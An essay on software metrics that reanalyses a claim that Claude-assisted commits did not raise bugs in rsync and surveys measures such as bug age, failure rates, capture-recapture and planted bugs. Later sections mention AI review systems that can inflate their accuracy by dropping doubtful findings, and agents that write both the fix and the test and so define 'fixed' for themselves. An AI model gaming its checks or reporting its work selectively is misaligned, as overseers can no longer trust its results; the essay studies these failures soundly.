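### Purslane's calculation

In early June, Alexis Purslane calculated a bug rate for 37 versions of rsync, going back to 2.4.6. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026) gives the number of bugs assigned to each version per 10 commits in that version. Claude's name was on nine of the 50 commits in version 3.4.2, which had 0.80 bugs per 10 commits, and on 28 of the 34 commits in version 3.4.3, which had 6.76. Their average is 3.78, about half the historical mean of 7.59.

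Purslane also compared this average with every pair of earlier versions and found that 46% of the pairs did at least as badly. Purslane concludes that the two releases look normal and that the outrage was about one unlucky version. Nine earlier versions had higher rates than 3.4.3, so this is a fair reply to anyone who called it an unprecedented disaster.

The historical mean is much less reliable because it depends heavily on version 3.4.1, which scores 113.33 bugs per 10 commits. That release probably drew little notice because it wasn't especially broken, though Purslane describes it as a broken release that nobody noticed because there was no AI to blame. It was a small repair to 3.4.0, released a day earlier, and its nine commits can hardly have introduced the 102 bugs assigned to it. Treated as one release, 3.4.0 and 3.4.1 have 108 bugs in 69 commits, or about 15.7 per 10. Leaving out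 3.4.1 lowers the historical mean to about 4.5.

Averaging the rates also gives the nine commits of 3.4.1 as much weight as the 909 commits of 3.0.0. We could instead add up all the bugs and divide by all the commits:

| Bugs per 10 commits | Earlier versions | 3.4.2 and 3.4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the versions' rates | 7.59 | 3.78 |
| The same without 3.4.1 | 4.5 | 3.78 |
| All bugs divided by all commits | 2.1 | 3.2 |
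| The same, counting only versions from 3.0.0 on | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Depending on the calculation, the releases made with Claude's help have half as many bugs per commit as earlier ones, slightly fewer, or about 50% more. None of these calculations is dishonest. The last is probably the fairest of the four, because rsync's recent versions have had much higher bug rates than those of 20 years ago, but it still relies on the same doubtful assignment of bugs to versions.

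### Assigning a bug to a version

Purslane assigned bugs from GitHub and the mailing list to whichever version was newest when somebody reported them. (Reports in Bugzilla, an older tracker, already include a version.) This works if people find bugs soon after a release, but often they don't.

According to the timeline quoted in *Re: UAF in rsync 3.4.1 and below* (Coopersmith, 2026), a memory bug entered rsync in March 2008 and Przemyslaw Frasunek reported it in April 2026. Counting bugs by report date would assign this one to 3.4.1, which came out almost 17 years after the bug was introduced. A security fix in 3.4.0 introduced another bug, which made rsync reject some legitimate links between folders. That bug would also count against 3.4.1 unless somebody reported it in the one day before 3.4.1 replaced 3.4.0.

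The rule can also count a problem against the wrong release. Version 3.4.2 began filling all newly allocated memory with zeros as a precaution, and 3.4.4 undid this after a complaint. Because the complaint arrived when 3.4.3 was the newest version, the rule would count it against 3.4.3. The commit carries Claude's name, but Tridgell has said that the idea and the change were his own, and that Claude had only tidied up a series of commits. A count of "Claude commits" therefore mixes code that Claude wrote with code that it only tidied up.

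It would be better to trace each bug to the change that caused it. Tiberium, a commenter on Hacker News, matched five recent commits to eight open issues, and the changelog for rsync 3.4.4 lists seven of the eight as fixed. But the eight issues aren't eight separate bugs. The changelog lists three of them, along with a fourth that Tiberium didn't include, under a single fix for systems on which rsync wouldn't build.

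The number of commits also depends partly on a project's habits. NewReleases' *github RsyncProject/rsync v3.4.3* lists nine pull requests for that version, one of which combined the security fixes. Many projects merge each pull request as a single commit. If rsync had done so for this version, the same code with the same 23 bugs would have scored 25.6, the second-worst result in Purslane's data, instead of 6.76.

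### Time at risk

A version that people have used for a year has had more time to collect bug reports than one that came out last week. Epidemiologists deal with the same problem by dividing cases by the time during which people could have fallen ill, which they call the time at risk. The release dates on rsync's website make a rough version of this possible:

| Version | Days as the newest | Bugs | Commits | Bugs per 10 commits | Bugs per week |
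|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.3 | 617 | 166 | 157 | 10.57 | 1.9 |
| 3.2.7 | 534 | 128 | 60 | 21.33 | 1.7 |
| 3.3.0 | 283 | 76 | 38 | 20.00 | 1.9 |
| 3.4.1 | 468 | 102 | 9 | 113.33 | 1.5 |
| 3.4.2 | 22 | 4 | 50 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 3.4.3 | about 14, when Purslane counted | 23 | 34 | 6.76 | about 11 |

People reported between 1.5 and 1.9 bugs a week in each of the first four versions, although one had nine commits and another had 157. Bug reports for rsync seem to have come in at a fairly steady pace, whatever was in the latest version. The large differences in bugs per commit come mostly from how long each version stayed the newest and how many commits it contained.

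By this measure 3.4.3 looks much worse, with at least six times the usual number of bugs a week. But this comparison is also unfair, because reports tend to arrive soon after a release and people were probably looking for faults because of the outrage. In the summer of 2020, versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.2 came out within about two weeks of each other. Together they collected 53 bugs in the 48 days before 3.2.3 replaced them, or nearly eight a week. Version 3.4.3 was evidently a rough release, though perhaps not much rougher than those. A fair comparison would count the bugs reported in the first two weeks after every release.

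Purslane rejects the suggestion to wait for more bugs because they will enter the data like any others. But most of them can't enter the data for 3.4.3, because since June 8 a new report on GitHub would count against 3.4.4, even if the fault came from 3.4.3. Such reports kept coming, at least for a while. On the page where testers discuss the 3.4.4 update for the Linux distribution Fedora (2026), one tester wrote that regression reports still seemed to be "pouring in", though another had noticed none.

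### Two releases are too few

Purslane posted the analysis on Hacker News as logicprog, in *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?*, and readers there raised several of these objections. One reader suspected the test had too little statistical power, meaning it would probably miss a harmful effect if there was one.

Purslane's own figures confirm this. By convention, a result counts as abnormal if fewer than 5% of the comparisons are as extreme. But 5.7% of the pairs of earlier versions include 3.4.1, and each of those pairs averages more than 56 bugs per 10 commits. The two new versions would have had to average about 57 to look abnormal, 15 times their actual average. Because 3.4.2 scored so low, users would have had to report about 385 bugs in 3.4.3 within two weeks to reach that average.

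Purslane replied that the critics had only the same two releases to go on, and that people who accuse a maintainer should have some evidence. This is right, and it is a good argument against the outrage, but it doesn't support the analysis's stronger claim that the data can show Claude's effect was "not harmful". Two releases can't show the direction of the effect, particularly when Claude's name is on fewer than a fifth of the commits in one of them.

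Readers objected in the comments that a mislabelled button counted as much as a failed backup, so Purslane had a language model rate the severity of about 2,000 reports and used the ratings to filter out those that weren't bugs. A revised version of the analysis put release 3.4.3 at 5.00, which would mean 17 bugs instead of 23. Purslane reports that weighting the bugs by severity made no material difference to the result. Better ratings still can't make up for having only two releases.

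### More flaws found, more changes, more regressions

Purslane quotes a commenter called jbert, who suggested that regressions could increase even if Claude's code is no worse than a person's, because AI tools find more security flaws and maintainers have to change more code than usual to fix them. Tridgell's own account is similar.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Version 3.4.3 fixed six vulnerabilities, and version 3.5.0 fixed 33 more. *The tool in your backups nobody patches* (Heaton, 2026) dates version 3.5.0 to August 13. The events of January 2025 support the last step, because they show that hurried security fixes were breaking things in rsync before Claude was involved. Version 3.4.0 was also a security release, none of its commits carried Claude's name, and the project had to repair regressions the next day.

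If this explanation is correct, dividing by commits removes the effect that users noticed. If AI-generated reports force the maintainer to make five times as many changes at the usual defect rate, a developer can truthfully say that the code is no worse than before, but a user who installs the update gets five times as many regressions. AI caused the extra regressions by increasing the number of changes, not by writing bad code.

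The explanation doesn't completely clear Claude. Filling new memory with zeros was optional, and a retired maintainer without an AI assistant might have made fewer optional changes. He might also have taken longer over the necessary ones, which would have given him more time for testing but left users exposed to known flaws for longer.

The critics' line count is no better a measure of what reached users. Dwyer reports that the test suite went from 45 shell scripts to 95 Python files in May. A commenter at OSnews thought that most of the new code was tests, which don't run during a backup, and the project kept the full new suite out of the 3.4.4 release. If an analyser counted the net gain of 10,000 lines as part of the program and found no defects in them, rsync's defect density would fall from 0.88 to about 0.75 without any change in what users run.

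### Rates for developers and rates for users

Each of these rates can be useful, but people often use one to answer a question that belongs to another.

| Who is asking | Question | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is a change written with Claude more likely to break something than one written without it? | Bugs traced to each change, for changes of similar size and difficulty |
| Developer | Which part of the program should we test or rewrite? | Bugs per 1,000 lines, with the same rules about which lines count |
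| Developer | Is it safe to publish the next release? | The share of similar releases that failed |
| User | Will this update break what I do? | Regressions in the update that affect my setup |
| User | How often will the program let me down this year? | Failures per user per month |

Only the user's last question divides by time instead of by something that the team produces. The result is harder to dilute because writing more code doesn't increase the denominator. In the example with 600 releases, the average release has become safer, as the developer says, but the service fails three times as often for a customer who receives all of them. If the number of customers has also tripled, and each failure affects only a few of them, the average customer may be no worse off.

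The numbers in Purslane's analysis were of little use to rsync users deciding whether to update in May 2026. That decision depended on how they used rsync, not on how many commits were in the release. Someone whose nightly backup relied on a neighbouring folder could lose that backup by installing 3.4.3, even if the other 22 bugs were harmless. Another user might never encounter any of the 23 bugs. Both also had to consider the risk of staying on 3.4.2 with its six known vulnerabilities, although three affected only servers with unusual settings.

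## Measures that stay informative when code is written faster

The bug rates in the rsync dispute combined regressions from recent changes with faults that had been in the program for years. Separating the two takes more work than dividing bugs by commits, but it distinguishes a team that fixes old faults from one that repairs its own recent mistakes.

### Fixes sorted by the age of the bug

To sort fixes by age, a team looks up the commit that introduced each bug and counts the time from that commit to the fix. In the Linux kernel, tags on fixes already identify that commit. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, version 6.17 fixed 245 bugs that 6.16 had introduced, and two that had been there since 2005, when the current records begin.

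Suppose a team fixes 100 bugs in a quarter and calls a bug new if a change from the same quarter introduced it. Suppose the team also catches half of its new bugs before the quarter ends.

| | Mostly old bugs | Mostly new bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Old bugs fixed | 80 | 20 |
| New bugs fixed | 20 | 80 |
| New bugs introduced | 40 | 160 |
| New bugs left in the code | 20 | 80 |
| Change in the total number of bugs | −60 | +60 |

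More generally, let *F* be the number of fixes, *f* the share of them that repair new bugs, and *p* the share of new bugs that the team catches within the quarter. The team introduces *fF*/*p* bugs and removes *F*, so

change in the number of bugs = *F*(*f*/*p* − 1)

The software ends the quarter with fewer bugs if *p* is larger than *f*. If 80 of a team's 100 fixes are for new bugs, the team has to fix more than 80% of its new bugs to reduce the total.

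Bug ages can mislead because recent bugs have had less time to come to light. A researcher named Qu, writing on Pebblebed's website, matched 125,183 Linux kernel fixes to the commits that introduced the bugs and found that the average bug lasted 2.1 years. About 13% lasted five years or more, but the share was 20% among bugs fixed in 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Linux researcher and developer says there are bugs in your kernel*. Some of that difference is unavoidable because the records start in 2005, so no bug fixed in 2008 could have a recorded age of more than four years. Qu also found that people now catch bugs faster, with 69% of those from 2022 found within a year. But any bugs from 2022 that take ten years to find aren't in the data yet.

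A team can avoid this problem by tracking every change for the same length of time. For each month's changes, it counts the bugs that people find within 90 days. The team can then compare changes from before and after it adopted coding agents, provided that people search equally hard for bugs in both periods.

Few projects outside the kernel record when bugs began. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared public vulnerability records from July to October 2026 with those from 2025. Monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old rose to between 6 and 11 times the 2025 rate, but the bug's age was available for only 2% to 3% of the records outside the kernel. Reports of younger bugs also rose, so the share of old bugs among the dated records grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

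A team rewarded for fixing old bugs could look for trivial faults in old code, or delay fixing new bugs until they count as old. Under the quarterly rule, a bug introduced on March 31 counts as old on April 1.

### Failures that users experience

Counting escaped defects helps a team judge its testing. To judge the harm to users, it's better to count failures, weight each by severity, and divide by hours of use, because an escaped defect may never affect anyone or may affect thousands of people.

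Suppose people use the calendar application for 200,000 hours a month. In January it loses four shifts and has 100 display glitches. In June it loses ten shifts and has 40 glitches. The number of failures has fallen from 104 to 50, but if a lost shift counts 50 times as much as a glitch, the weighted failure rate has risen from 150 to 270 per 100,000 hours of use.

This measure avoids the denominator problems of bugs per commit, and mistakes that the team fixes before release don't inflate it. Anthropic reported that one class of API errors became a thousand times rarer, which is a similar measure but isn't weighted by severity.

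The choice of weights can change the result. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a test in which seven AI models searched 12 parts of Windows for bugs. The researchers weighted each bug by the maximum reward for its type in one of Microsoft's bounty programmes, so a flaw that gave a local attacker more privileges counted 16 times as much as a simple crash. Grok 4.7 found 25 bugs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19, but DeepSeek's were worth more ($68,000 compared with $57,500). If the weights had been four for the two most serious classes, two for information leaks and one for crashes, Grok would have led by 53 points to 50. A team should therefore choose its weights before it sees the results.

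The easiest ways to cheat on a failure rate are to relabel severe failures as minor or to make the program return an empty answer instead of an error message. User complaints are a partial check. Small teams also have too little data to estimate the rate precisely. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one failure every 330 hours, at 95% confidence.

### Bugs that come back

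The reopening rate is the share of a month's fixes that somebody reopens within, say, 90 days. It reveals failed repairs, which add to the fix count as if they had succeeded. But it would miss the failed fix by the programmer who restored the nurse's shift from a backup, because the payroll department's complaint about missing overtime would be recorded as a new bug. To catch such cases, someone has to check whether each new bug has the same cause as an earlier one.

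A team can lower its reopening rate by discouraging people from reopening reports, or by asking them to file new ones. The rate can also rise because people check fixes more closely. Stenberg says that when curl announces security fixes, people immediately use AI to look for omissions in them and for similar mistakes nearby. This raises the number of known repeats even if the fixes are as good as before.

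Some faulty fixes take far longer than 90 days to show up. Bitdefender describes a kernel fix for a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The fix introduced a memory-management bug that lasted 19 years.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

Lbath and colleagues note that three companies shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code with AI, but that these figures count "fixes shipped, not vulnerabilities left". Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can roughly estimate how many bugs are left.

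Suppose one search finds 60 bugs and a second, independent search finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the bugs that the first had found. If it also found half of all the bugs, there must be about 100:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of bugs found by each search, and *m* is the number found by both. Together the searches found 80 different bugs, so about 20 remain. The Chapman estimate, a variant that works better with small numbers, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives a total of 99.

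Researchers have used this method on software inspections since 1992. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Briand and colleagues later tested it on documents they had seeded with 15 to 29 known defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors, so a calculation from two searches is only a rough guide.

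The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same bugs. If the program contains another 100 bugs that neither search can detect, the calculation still gives 20 remaining when the true number is 120. The estimate can also be too low when both searches can detect every bug, if some bugs are harder for both to find. Suppose there are 200 bugs, and each search has a 50% chance of finding each of the 100 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 100 hard ones. On average, each search finds 60, with 26 in common, so the estimate is about 138. The team would think that 44 bugs remained, when there were 106.

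Two searches are likely to share blind spots when both use AI, as with repeated AI reviews. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which programs were written in several versions so that a mistake in one might not affect the others. Three versions written by language models gave only 43% of the benefit that fully independent versions would have. But *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that spreading the same number of searches over several models found more known vulnerabilities, because the models' blind spots only partly overlapped.

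A different method may help more than a different model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection flaw that Snyk's static analyser had found, but none of its cross-site request forgery flaws, which trick a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. (Snyk sells the analyser and used its findings as the answer key, so this isn't a fair contest between the two.)

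The Windows experiment has enough data for a rough estimate of the total number of bugs. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities that had been in the tested version. The seven models had found 58 of these, plus 70 bugs that Microsoft hadn't fixed by September, for a total of about 128. Treating Microsoft's fixes as one search and the models' findings as the other gives 228 × 128 / 58, or about 500 bugs. Microsoft and the models had found 298 between them, so about 200 would remain unfound.

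That could be too low, because some bugs were much easier to find than others. Of the 70 unfixed bugs, 54 were each found by only one model, while the other 16 were found by an average of 3.5 models each. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of capture-recapture that allow for such differences, though they can't reveal bugs that no search could find.

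The Windows estimate could also be too high. Three-quarters of the models' findings came from three of the 12 parts. If Microsoft's own searchers concentrated on the other nine, the two lists would overlap less than if the searches had been independent. False alarms and unnoticed duplicates also raise an estimate. In the first example, if ten of the second search's 50 findings were false, the correct estimate would be 80 instead of 100.

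A company that wanted a low estimate of remaining bugs could run the same model twice with the same instructions and call the searches independent. The two runs would find many of the same bugs, which would suggest that few remained. Relying on the number of bugs found in one search would be no safer. In May 2026, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reported that Mythos had found just one. The next month, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, including one from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. By late November, the project had confirmed 81 for the year.

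### Planting bugs to test the search

A team can test a search more directly by planting bugs in a copy of the program. If it plants 20 and the search finds 15, the search has caught 75%. If the search also found 60 real bugs, the program probably had about 80 real bugs in total, of which 20 remain. With only 20 planted bugs, the true number remaining could be anywhere from about 6 to 58. The calculation with old and new fixes requires *p*, the share of new bugs caught, and the same test gives a rough value for it.

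All this assumes that the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones. A team could get a flattering result by planting obvious mistakes, so someone outside the team should choose the bugs. Even realistic bugs can give a misleading result if there are too few in each file. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in files with one each, but only 46% in files with nine. Newer models probably do better, but a team should still test them with several bugs per file.

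Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted bugs in eight programs and kept clean copies of seven, so that comparing the versions identified the planted bugs. Each AI review system examined every program three times. A system that made a single pass found the planted bug in 14 of 24 attempts, while one that took a second look found it in 22. The difference seemed statistically significant (*p* = 0.017) until Kwon accounted for the three attempts on each program not being independent (*p* = 0.0625). A reliable comparison needs more programs rather than more attempts on the same eight.

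Kwon also warns that a review system can look more accurate by dropping its doubtful findings. Suppose it reports 100 bugs, of which 70 are real. If it drops 40 findings, including 15 real ones, its accuracy rises from 70% to 92%, but those 15 real bugs go unreported. Planted bugs can reveal this, because the system will drop some of them too.

### Three organisational designs

Good measures can still fail if people use them badly. Organisations can pair measures that trade off against each other, avoid tying them to individual pay, or have someone independent do the scoring.

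Microsoft uses the first two designs in EngThrive, a measurement system that covers tens of thousands of its developers. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system tracks speed, ease and quality together, and counts an improvement in one only if the other two hold steady or improve. Developers' wellbeing is a further check. In the first two months of remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20%, but 78% of developers said they felt burned out. Managers see figures only for teams of at least five, so individual programmers have much less reason to pad the count.

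One of its two main quality measures, pull requests per incident, has the same weakness as other rates that divide by output. If a team goes from 100 pull requests and five incidents a month to 1,000 pull requests and 25 incidents, its score doubles from 20 to 40, even though its users suffer five times as many incidents. The other measure, the time taken to bring an incident under control, would improve if the team had many extra incidents that were easy to resolve.

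Houck and colleagues support the system with internal case studies:

- A division with thousands of developers set a target for uninterrupted working time. Within eight weeks it had risen by 2.1 hours a week per developer, twice the gain in a control group, and "bad days" had fallen by 25%.
- A group of about 4,000 developers deliberately gamed a measure of how soon new employees submit their first pull request, by giving them trivial ones. Those employees submitted 23% more pull requests in their first year than a control group.
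- A group of 3,000 developers adopted an AI agent for handling incidents, and its time to control them improved 2.4 times as fast as the company's. This was not a controlled experiment, as Houck and colleagues point out.

These results suggest that measurement can help an organisation find and remove obstacles. The second result also supports the idea that gaming does little harm if it requires useful work, since even a trivial pull request makes a new employee set up the tools. But its long-term benefit was also measured by counting pull requests. Houck and colleagues do not report, for any of these cases, whether users ran into fewer bugs.

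The third design has someone other than the producer score the work. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). They identify a problem: tests can become the standard of correctness simply because they exist. An agent that writes both the repair and the test effectively decides for itself what "fixed" means. In a case described in *Context Engineering* (2026), Claude caught none of 12 errors in its own work that a separate reviewer later found. One case is too little evidence to estimate how much a separate reviewer usually adds.

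An independent scorer also needs checking. Kwon's first scoring, done by hand, credited four empty answers with a total of six findings. In the Windows experiment, GPT-6 Sol judged all the reports, including its own. It rejected all 30 deliberately wrong explanations of real crashes that the researchers used to test it, and people overturned only one of its 277 acceptances in the main experiment.

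The three designs address different problems. Pairing helps when a team gains speed by neglecting quality. Removing individual rewards reduces padding, but a manager can still misread an unpadded total. A separate scorer can reject false fixes, but a real fix to last week's mistake will still count. None of them corrects for a larger volume of code, so an organisation also needs measures that do.

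### Counting only changes that pass every check

In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) proposed in September that organisations count "production-qualified changes". A change scores 1 if it passes every required check and 0 if it fails any of them, such as a test, security scan or deployment check. Dividing the number of qualified changes by the number that agents propose gives a success rate, and dividing it by time gives a measure of output.

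Counting releases instead of commits avoids crediting a team for code that never reaches users. Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which estimated that autonomous agents increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Measuring productivity by commits would have greatly overstated the gain.

A qualified change can still contain a bug. The March change to the calendar application would have qualified, because it passed its tests and review and the company released it. The July repair would also have qualified, so the team would have got credit for both the mistake and its correction. To prevent this, a team could cancel a change's credit if somebody traces a bug to it within six months. Bhati also proposes tracking the share of agents' changes that later cause an incident, a security problem or another escaped defect, which would be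 a sensible paired measure.

The score depends heavily on which checks a change needs. Bhati would require fewer checks for low-risk changes, which is reasonable, but this gives teams an incentive to label risky changes as low-risk. Under the formula, a change with no required checks qualifies automatically.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. The studies Bhati reviews support the view that checking has become a bottleneck, but Bhati reports no trial of the measure and describes it as a construct "to be validated". EngThrive, by contrast, has years of use and some comparisons with control groups to support it.

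### Whether people will game every measure

Each of these measures can be gamed, so replacing the bug-fix count partly just changes how people cheat, but some measures are much harder to game than others. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the amount of padding equals the reward per unit divided by how steeply the cost of padding rises. If that cost rises five times as steeply, people pad one-fifth as much for the same reward.

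Failures per hour are harder to game than the number of repairs. A team can split one repair into five in a few minutes, but hiding failures from users is much harder, because the people who lost their shifts already know. The team could switch off its error reports, but it would have to keep explaining why customers were complaining. Even when nobody is cheating, failures per hour are closer to what users care about.

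Coding agents can make it easier to cheat on a measure, for instance by finding hundreds of trivial faults in old code within a day, so a measure that was safe last year may need rechecking. The measures closest to harm are also slow, and a small team might wait a year for enough serious failures to compare. In the meantime, the team could use age-sorted fixes and planted bugs to guide its work, then check whether they had predicted the failures. It would help if at least one measure did not affect anyone's bonus.

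### Bug-fix counts as a sign of workload

Fix counts are still useful for planning capacity, because every bug takes time to understand and repair, no matter who introduced it or when. If 120 reports arrive each month and a team rejects 20 and fixes 80, its backlog grows by 20 a month, and it needs about 25% more capacity to keep up. This calculation works for both old and new bugs, as long as the average work per bug stays about the same.

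Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities per kernel release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000, overwhelming developers. In April, Linus Torvalds had suspected that AI tools would keep finding small problems for a while and that this might be the "new normal" (Torvalds, 2026, in *Linux 7.0*). The increase shows that the kernel needed more people to review and test fixes, but not whether the kernel was getting better or worse.

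The strain at curl also affected Stenberg personally. In a May post that Willison quotes, he wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. In late October, the project began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. In November, it merged a little over 200 bug fixes in just over three weeks, but 11 of the 41 real problems from Anthropic's scan were still pending when Stenberg wrote about them.

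Counting only fixes would understate the work at such a project, since it leaves out rejected reports and those people haven't reached. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the reports that various programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of carefully selected reports. A project should therefore track reports received, rejected, fixed and still open together. If the list of open reports is growing, the project can recruit more people, ask for fewer and better reports, or decide which minor bugs to leave alone.
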